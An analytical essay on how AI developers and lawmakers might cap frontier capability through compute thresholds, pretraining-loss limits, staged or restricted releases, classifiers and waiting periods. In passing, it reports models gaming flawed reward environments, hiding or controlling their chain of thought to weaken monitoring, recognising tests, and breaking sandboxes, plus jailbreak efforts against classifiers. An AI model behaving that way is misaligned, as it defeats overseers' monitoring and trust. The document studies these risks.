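On the day Anthropic published its curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. IT之家 (ITHome), another Chinese technology site, reports that Kaplan disclosed the same thing.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still large enough to train a dense model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. According to a note on the blog of Willison (2025), a software developer, Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Most of the next year's models still stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, although the best of them were far stronger than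 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Synced reports that Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed so much that total training compute is now a much worse guide to ability than pretraining loss is. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, most of which may not be counted in the total for one training run.

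This makes published scaling laws a less reliable starting point for any plan. A developer that wanted a model as capable as Fable 5.2 and estimated the compute from older models would probably buy too much. If its algorithms were as good as Anthropic's, it would build a stronger model than it intended. Planning from loss avoids this particular mistake because loss already reflects the quality of the algorithms and data used in pretraining.

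### What caused the faster progress

OpenAI attributes the bend in its curve mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Outside evidence fits this account fairly well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. One reason was a shortage of chips, since a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Epoch AI's researchers expected pretraining compute to grow again with GPT-6.

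The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, builds a fuller explanation on the same idea and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026, close to the bend, it had a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months later by gw's estimate, long enough for one or more further runs at a larger scale. On this view, the steep part of the curve is mostly a company catching up, and its slope is little guide to the years ahead. gw argues that other explanations should have to beat this one, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

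At Anthropic the evidence for automation is stronger but still contested. METR's separate study of the company found that its progress on the capabilities index had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.)

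nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler reading. OpenAI's scores sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up about twofold in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. The loss curves support half of this argument. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat when its scores accelerated in 2024, so better pretraining can't have been the main cause. They don't settle the other half, because Anthropic's loss was falling while its scores sped up.

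The same difficulty affects Pachocki's claim that progress in pretraining produced the breakthroughs in mathematics. Mowshowitz accepts the account of what happened but points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so a low loss and a new ability tend to appear together even if one doesn't cause the other. Two companies' histories aren't enough to separate the effects of loss from those of reinforcement learning, data and tools, because all four were changing at once.

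A better test would give the same post-training to models with different losses. Shen and colleagues did this with small chess models, and those with lower pretraining loss almost always finished with higher scores. Anthropic has a similar comparison at the frontier, because it post-trained Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as one batch, according to Synced. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 differ by 0.006 in loss, and the one with the lower loss scored 2 points higher on the AECI. The line through Anthropic's recent models would give a gap of 3.3 points, and a change in test conditions could erase a gap of 2 points.

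## What developers have chosen to release

Developers can't tell exactly how strong a finished model will be from its pretraining loss, so they test their models and then decide which to release, to whom, and with what restrictions. The record of these decisions, which goes back to 2019, is weak evidence about whether a developer could have built a model to a chosen level of capability, because companies rarely publish the level they aimed for. In nearly every case, they chose among a few models they had already trained or wrote rules about who could use one.

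### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had developed in four sizes. It published the smallest and withheld the three larger ones because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email, or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions tended to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI would study the risks of each size before releasing the next.

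| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Size relative to the previous release | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times | 6.91 |

In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text written by GPT-2 models of different sizes. Doubling the parameters between the two middle sizes raised the score by about 0.6 points, but doubling them again to reach the largest size added only 0.2. OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason to release the largest model.

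Other measurements gave reasons for caution. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four ideologies. Developers who base a release decision on how much the next size adds therefore have to choose what to measure first.

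The main criticism was that others could build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling trained their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $50,000 in cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report that the replica's perplexity was similar to the original's on most datasets. They published the weights in August, more than two months before OpenAI did. A student in Munich planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's control over access to the largest model therefore depended partly on whether outsiders released their own versions.

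MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports mixed reactions. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of a similar model, Grover, approved of the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

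OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months. This doesn't show that staging prevented misuse, since the full model may have been too weak to do much harm. Solaiman and colleagues expected staging to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills, and accepted that motivated groups could replicate the results. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give future developers a full test case.

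The episode also made parameter count a rough standard for what was safe to publish. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, on the grounds that it was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. But Solaiman and colleagues point out that Grover's training data made it more reliable than GPT-2 at writing believable news, while GPT-2's broader training could make it easier to misuse in other ways. They knew of no clear way to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths.

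### Sizes set by cost and chips

Developers also choose sizes for commercial reasons. A larger model makes every answer more expensive. As an illustration, suppose a company has 10,000 chips for serving customers, each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and each token takes two operations per active parameter:

| Active parameters | Tokens per second | Answers per second, at 5,000 tokens each |
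|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 5 million | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 500,000 | 100 |

With a fixed number of chips, a model ten times as large can serve roughly a tenth as many customers, though memory also limits real systems. For the same cost, a developer could instead keep the smaller model and let it reason ten times as long, which on some benchmarks would raise its score from 20% to about 50%. Reinforcement learning is another reason to choose a smaller model, because the model has to write an enormous number of answers during training.

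These costs and OpenAI's shortage of chips help explain why GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Better post-training and longer reasoning could make up for the smaller pretraining run. The estimate is of compute, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 has fewer parameters.

Anthropic sells models of several sizes at the same time. Its Mythos models are larger than its Opus and Sonnet models, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* gives size as one reason the first Mythos model scored above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for that model as for Opus, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*. Two months later it launched a successor that was about as strong or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. By November it had cut the price by another 20%, and TechRadar's *‘It feels like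 working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that Anthropic still recommended the cheaper Opus 5.5 for everyday work.

Chip supply can also determine who gets a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it until the company had enough capacity to restore it to subscriptions.

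A developer who sizes a model this way chooses a cost before training, then tries to get the best performance it can at that cost and accepts whatever level results.

### Anthropic and the frontier

A company could also set its target relative to its rivals and launch nothing stronger than what they already sell. Some people who had talked with Anthropic's leaders reported that the company intended not to launch models that advanced the frontier. Others dispute that it ever made such a commitment.

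Anthropic's early conduct is consistent with either account. It at first offered Claude only to users it had approved, according to Vox's 2023 profile *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Vox also reports that the company believed it had to build advanced models to lead on safety. A company can build such a model without selling it, so this belief doesn't show what Anthropic intended for its launches.

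Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 3 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. That is about six months of progress at the frontier's pace in 2024, before reasoning models. If, as reported, Anthropic had intended to stay behind or level, it abandoned that intention with this release.

The case also shows why such a target is hard to hit. A 3-point lead is small compared with the uncertainty in such scores, and the target changes whenever a competitor launches a new model. Sonnet was the middle of Anthropic's three sizes, so a rule against releasing the largest would not have prevented the launch.

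Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now argues openly for being at the frontier. The company's strategy is to adopt safety practices that put pressure on competitors to match them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's view that this works only for a company at the frontier. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

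### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software so that they could fix such flaws first. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to the effort, called Project Glasswing.

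On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's launch page, both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifts in Mythos. The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

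At launch, Fable 5 worked like this:

1. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check for requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or that look like attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers.
2. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user is told.
3. Otherwise Fable answers at full strength.

More than 95% of early sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. Anthropic thus set two levels of performance for one product, depending on the subject. It didn't have to train a new model for the lower level, because it already had a weaker one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

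Classifiers can reduce a dangerous ability much further than selling a smaller model would. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Opus 5.5, the next model down in the range, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, about 8 percentage points fewer. By contrast, Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tests.

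The classifiers look better in this comparison than they would against attackers, because nobody tried to evade them in those tests. In separate work, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards on any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such techniques entirely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

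The classifiers were also crude at first, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Anthropic could refine them without changing the model, and it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports that flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, which raises the lower of the two levels as well.

OpenAI also limits one model, GPT-Rosalind, to approved users, and in April 2026 it was planning to give a cybersecurity product to a small group of partners, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*.

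Such restrictions last only while the company controls the model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it. Stability AI lost that ability with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the company had planned to offer the model through its own servers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days. An unauthorised group gained access even to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic.

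Competitors also catch up. Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Restricting access therefore gave defenders a head start of some months, but a permanent restriction on Mythos would not have stopped others from developing a similar ability.

### Internal models and the November hold

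By November 2026, both leading companies had stronger models than the ones they sold. Anthropic's best internal model scored about 7 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's version of the Epoch index, equivalent to roughly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

On November 24 Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat for rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. According to a summary of the report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or even to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds a third option, offering the models only through particular business,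 scientific and mathematical applications.

The applications option is similar to Fable's safeguards, except that it lists permitted uses instead of prohibited ones. This is easier to enforce because the company doesn't have to recognise every dangerous request, but the model loses most of its commercial value.

Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the risk, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. It can still be stolen, and it can do damage while staff test it. Business Today notes that the Axios report links unreleased models to the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A cap on release would not have prevented that break-in.

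On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards against misuse that were not yet strong enough. Amodei also announced a delay to the next training run. Existing models stayed on sale. Anthropic therefore held the capability available to the public at the level of its last release, Fable 5.2, and made the next release depend on progress in safeguards. It did not announce a score above which it would withhold a model.

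### Doubts about the stated reasons

Companies profit when people believe their products are powerful, which is a reason to distrust these warnings. Big Technology asks whether calling a model "most dangerous" has become a way to advertise it as "most powerful", and whether Anthropic held Mythos back because it lacked the computing power to serve it. Mint points out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests, and stood to gain from the results. Sceptics can also cite GPT-2, because the harm OpenAI feared from it never happened.

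Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, replies that the two cases differ. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution because it didn't know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic was concerned about a specific ability that it had demonstrated on real software. Mowshowitz admits to taking Anthropic's word for much of this, but argues that a false claim would have backfired quickly once the partners tried the model. Mint also sees support for the claim in Google's decision to join Project Glasswing, since Google competes directly with Anthropic.

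Limited computing capacity clearly affected the launch of Fable 5, as Anthropic's subscription terms show, and it may have affected the April decision as well. But it can't explain why Anthropic still kept Mythos 5 for selected users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so serving a customer with either should take about the same amount of computing. The restriction makes sense only if Anthropic kept it because of the safeguards.

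The November announcements are harder to check. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for its dates and alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blog also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and the essay about holding back followed eleven days after that. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone timed the warnings to suit the company's finances. It also accepts that the training delay was probably real, because Anthropic disclosed it in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

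Amodei responds to such criticism by saying that holding Mythos-class models back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Only two of those four months are on the public record, since the company announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Fable 5 on June 9. The February date rests on Amodei's word. GLM-5.3's rapid progress makes the claimed loss plausible, because a lead that rivals erase within months loses value while it goes unused.

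Independent evidence is much better for some of these decisions than for others. Anyone can download all four GPT-2 models and compare them. Glasswing's partners could test Mythos Preview on their own code, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has since reported that Mythos 5.2 did roughly twice as well as its predecessor at finding flaws. The public had only Anthropic's figures and the accounts of unnamed employees for the models that the company was holding back in early December.

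## Limits set in advance: compute, loss and capability tests

When a company holds back a finished model, it already knows roughly what the model can do. Lawmakers and some companies now want limits that apply before training starts. They could set these limits on training compute, pretraining loss or capability test scores. Compute is the easiest to measure early but the least informative about ability. Capability tests are the most informative, but a developer can get final results only after building the model. Loss falls in between on both counts.

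### Compute thresholds in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, according to Synced. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A developer that crosses any of these thresholds takes on extra duties but can still train a model of any size.

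President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had already set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The case for using compute was mostly practical. A developer can calculate it before training from C ≈ 6ND, and regulators can compare the figure with the company's chips and electricity bills. The strongest models of the time also used the most compute, so a high threshold covered them and left out universities and small companies. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American one.

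The case for compute thresholds is much weaker now that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but the duties for launching a new frontier model don't apply to a stronger model trained below the threshold. A developer can also stay below a threshold by distilling a larger model into a smaller one, or by using its compute for experiments and synthetic data instead of the training run.

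Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold lower threshold would make up for log 10 / log 6 = 1.3 years of progress, or 2.1 years if the compute needed fell only threefold a year. The true rate is very uncertain, so legislators can't simply write a schedule of reductions into a statute. The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it used less compute than the threshold.

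### Anthropic's fourfold checkpoints

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an early attempt to adjust compute for better algorithms. Anthropic committed to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the compute that older training methods would have needed to produce an equally good model, and Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as loss. It also committed to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

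As a safety margin in the policy, Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a dangerous ability would appear. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning at one checkpoint, it would trigger it at the next, after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute could then still grow by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the ability appeared.

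This arithmetic works only if ability rises predictably with effective compute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but very different AECI scores. A checkpoint based on loss alone would not have triggered any new tests, so the three-month rule was necessary.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the three-month rule with a trigger of six months' worth of accumulated post-training improvements. Since February 2026 its policy has relied mainly on regular risk reports assessing the dangers of its models and the strength of its safeguards. These reports can cover far more than a compute figure, but they depend much more on judgement. Mowshowitz welcomes them but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework separate from its own policy to comply with SB 53.

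### The case for a common loss limit

In OpenAI's November essay, Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define a concrete milestone for this progress in advance. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Once developers reached the milestone, they could move on to the next limit.

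The best argument for limiting loss is that the most worrying abilities may be ones nobody expects. A capability test covers only the abilities its designers thought of, whereas a loss limit restricts the process that produces new ones. Loss also remains informative after models saturate older benchmarks. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, so they can stop before turning the pretrained model into a capable agent.

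Unlike compute, loss also reflects better algorithms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, who isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone. The researcher prefers it because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

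Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He also expects today's alignment audits to become less reliable as loss falls, partly because models will get better at recognising tests. If he is right, developers need to agree on a limit soon, while they can still trust their tests.

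Pachocki's proposal doesn't yet set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If the first limit were 0.70, OpenAI at its recent pace could reach it about two and a half months after its November internal model, which would leave developers very little time to agree on the milestone.

Pachocki acknowledges that companies' loss figures are hard to compare, that they don't reflect advances outside pretraining or correspond directly to any task people care about, and that the lowest possible loss is unknown.

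If each loss limit were 0.02 below the previous one, each step would probably allow a larger gain in ability than the one before. Developers would need to make the steps smaller over time, but they wouldn't know how quickly because the loss floor is unknown.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply to all four objections. They think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test dataset. They see the missing link to real tasks and the unknown floor as problems for deciding when to apply a limit, but they already see enough reasons to slow down. That argument will persuade only people who share their view of the danger. They take more seriously the gap outside pretraining, which was Kaplan's first objection to the proposal.

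### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim. He writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he welcomes shared measures for slowing frontier AI development. But he objects to using loss as the limit.

He argues first that a loss limit doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is stronger. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the cap. They conclude that a loss limit is incomplete but still worth having, and Pachocki proposes combining loss with other measurements. That is a fair defence of the limit as one part of a larger scheme, but the scheme would then have to rely mostly on the other measurements to limit what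 finished models can do.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ more from that of the training text. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning. As Synced summarises the argument, customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer loses nothing by letting it rise.

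Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur in the text. Less extreme changes can also have a large effect. If a developer trains its model to give a probability of one in a million to a group of tokens that makes up 1% of the test text, the loss on each of those tokens is −ln(0.000001) = 13.8. This adds almost 0.14 to the average loss, which is close to OpenAI's entire improvement of 0.149 from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

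An auditor would catch that trick by checking the loss on different kinds of token. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out abilities the developer may have hidden. They acknowledge that some cases would be hard to judge, because a developer might have good technical reasons to change its tokeniser or to train the model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could make its loss figures misleading.

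The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards riskier training. They could take a smaller model pretrained with less compute and apply much more reinforcement learning, or move some next-token prediction into that later stage. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring contains a mistake, more training makes the model better at exploiting it. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

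Kaplan supports this argument with automated alignment audits of four models that Anthropic post-trained as one batch. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from weaker to stronger pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak evidence for the claim. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but the comparison doesn't test what happens when a developer gives a weak pretrained model far more reinforcement learning. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. A study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* is somewhat reassuring. Among models that reason about how they are being evaluated, those that did better in the evaluation also tended to behave better in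 real use.

Stronger pretraining has its own risk, which is OpenAI's main concern. Models with lower loss depend less on written reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought on request better than earlier models could, which is unwelcome when developers rely on that chain of thought for monitoring. He replies that better pretraining also produces better monitoring models. Public evidence is too limited to show which risk is greater. If both are serious, developers need to limit pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

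Larsen and colleagues also warn that, under a loss limit, developers would keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use. If someone stole these, or if the limit ended, progress could jump. For example, if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given capability sixfold during a year-long limit, the developer could then increase its effective compute sixfold in one step. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after a fourfold increase. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think the time gained probably outweighs the drawbacks of the later catch-up, but they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

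### Capability tests and waiting periods

Many developers already have frameworks that name certain abilities in advance and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test for this. Novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model improves their success rate.

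A capability test measures the danger much more directly than loss or compute does. But it can be run only once the model exists, when someone could already steal it or misuse it inside the company. It also covers only the abilities that testers thought of, and the result depends on how well they bring them out.

Kaplan argues that developers have less reason to fake a low score on a general capabilities index than to fake a high loss. To score low, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about a good one, and auditors would be more likely to notice that lie than a faked loss. That is true of a finished product, but a developer could get a low score by testing the model under poor conditions, as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. A rule based on such scores would have to specify the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts.

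Kaplan therefore proposes a combination of measures:

1. Use pretraining loss as an early warning.
2. Measure general capability after post-training, with an index such as the ECI.
3. Test whether the model can evade monitoring.
4. Track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved.
5. Let independent evaluators inside the company test its unreleased models.
6. Wait for a period before using a new model to develop its successors.

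Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but his five principles for legislation include "speed limits" on self-improvement. UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, under this proposal, a company could not use a significantly more powerful model to improve later models for roughly 60 to 90 days after training it. Regulators could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.

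Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait, in which it won't use a model for research that advances capabilities for 14 days after training it. It has also delayed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its progress on security is unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects continue during the delay.

A waiting period limits the pace of development without setting a maximum level. The table shows how far the frontier would normally advance in each period, at the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year:

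| Measure | Length | Normal progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 1.6 points |
| Amodei's proposed legal minimum | 60–90 days | 2.3–3.5 points |

The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because people and older models would keep doing research. But the legal version could still disrupt the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic's internal models from August, September and November were about six weeks apart on average. If the rule covered all three, a wait of 60 to 90 days would usually be longer than the gap between one model and the next.

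Amodei's fifth principle comes closer to a cap. The law could limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would let a regulator set the thresholds.

Altman and Brockman published their own statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, November 30. It calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". UA.News describes these limits as flexible and tiered. To move up a tier, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against that tier's risks, and the first requirement would be that people can see and understand what the model is doing. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI would give up superintelligence if building it meant losing human control.

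OpenAI also describes perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ for models and promises to publish its results regularly. But a loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any known distance above human ability. To limit how far AI exceeds people, OpenAI would also need tests that compare models with people, and someone would have to decide when a company qualified for the next tier.

### A ceiling that falls between two models

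Suppose Anthropic had agreed to an AECI ceiling of 183 before it built its latest internal models, which scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. If the scores were exact, the company could keep the September model, which is 1.2 points below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 181, it would have to go back to the August model, which is 5.2 points below. A developer may therefore have to give up more performance when the gaps between its models are larger.

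Suppose the company has to choose its training plan in advance, and its forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it aims for exactly 183, it has an even chance of going over.

| Level aimed for | Chance of exceeding 183 |
|---|---|
| 183 | 50% |
| 181 | 16% |
| 179.7 | 5% |
| 178.3 | 1% |

To have a 95% chance of staying under the ceiling, the company must aim for 179.7, which is below the score of the model it already had in September. Even if its forecasts were never off by more than 2 points, it would have to aim for 181. Training a new model in one step would therefore make little sense, although there appears to be room for one under the ceiling.

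Measurement error leaves the company even less room. Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5, or about 1.6 points either way. If the AECI is equally uncertain, a model must score no more than about 181.4 for the company to be 95% confident that its true level is below 183. The September model scores slightly above that, so the company would have to use the August model, which is more than 7 points below the ceiling.

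The company could get much closer by taking smaller steps. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, a tenfold increase in compute added about 8 points to the ECI. At that rate, the 4.5 points between the September and November models would correspond to a 3.7-fold increase in effective compute, close to the fourfold interval in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A one-point step would take about a third more compute. If the company tested a model at every one-point step, it could stop between 180.4 and 181.4, at least 4.6 points above the August model.

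Early stopping also doesn't require an accurate forecast if the developer post-trains and tests copies of its saved checkpoints. This works only within a single run with a stable recipe, and the three internal models may differ in more than the amount of training. The developer would still need separate tests for the abilities that worry it most.

### What a company can do alone

A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to delay a training run, wait before using a new model or publish the model's loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have already done some of these things. Keeping to a limit is much harder for a company when its competitors exceed it. Amodei says voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can ensure wide compliance. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that cautious companies don't lose out to competitors that ignore the risks. But UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't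 explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

People who object to American limits usually point to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy proven ways to save compute and pick up leaked ideas. If American companies delayed every release by six months, Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

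These estimates support temporary delays better than a permanent ceiling. If American companies stopped at a fixed level, Chinese developers would reach it, perhaps in 7 months at their present pace or in a little over a year if they had to do more of the work themselves. A longer-lasting ceiling would require China's agreement or some other way to restrain its developers.

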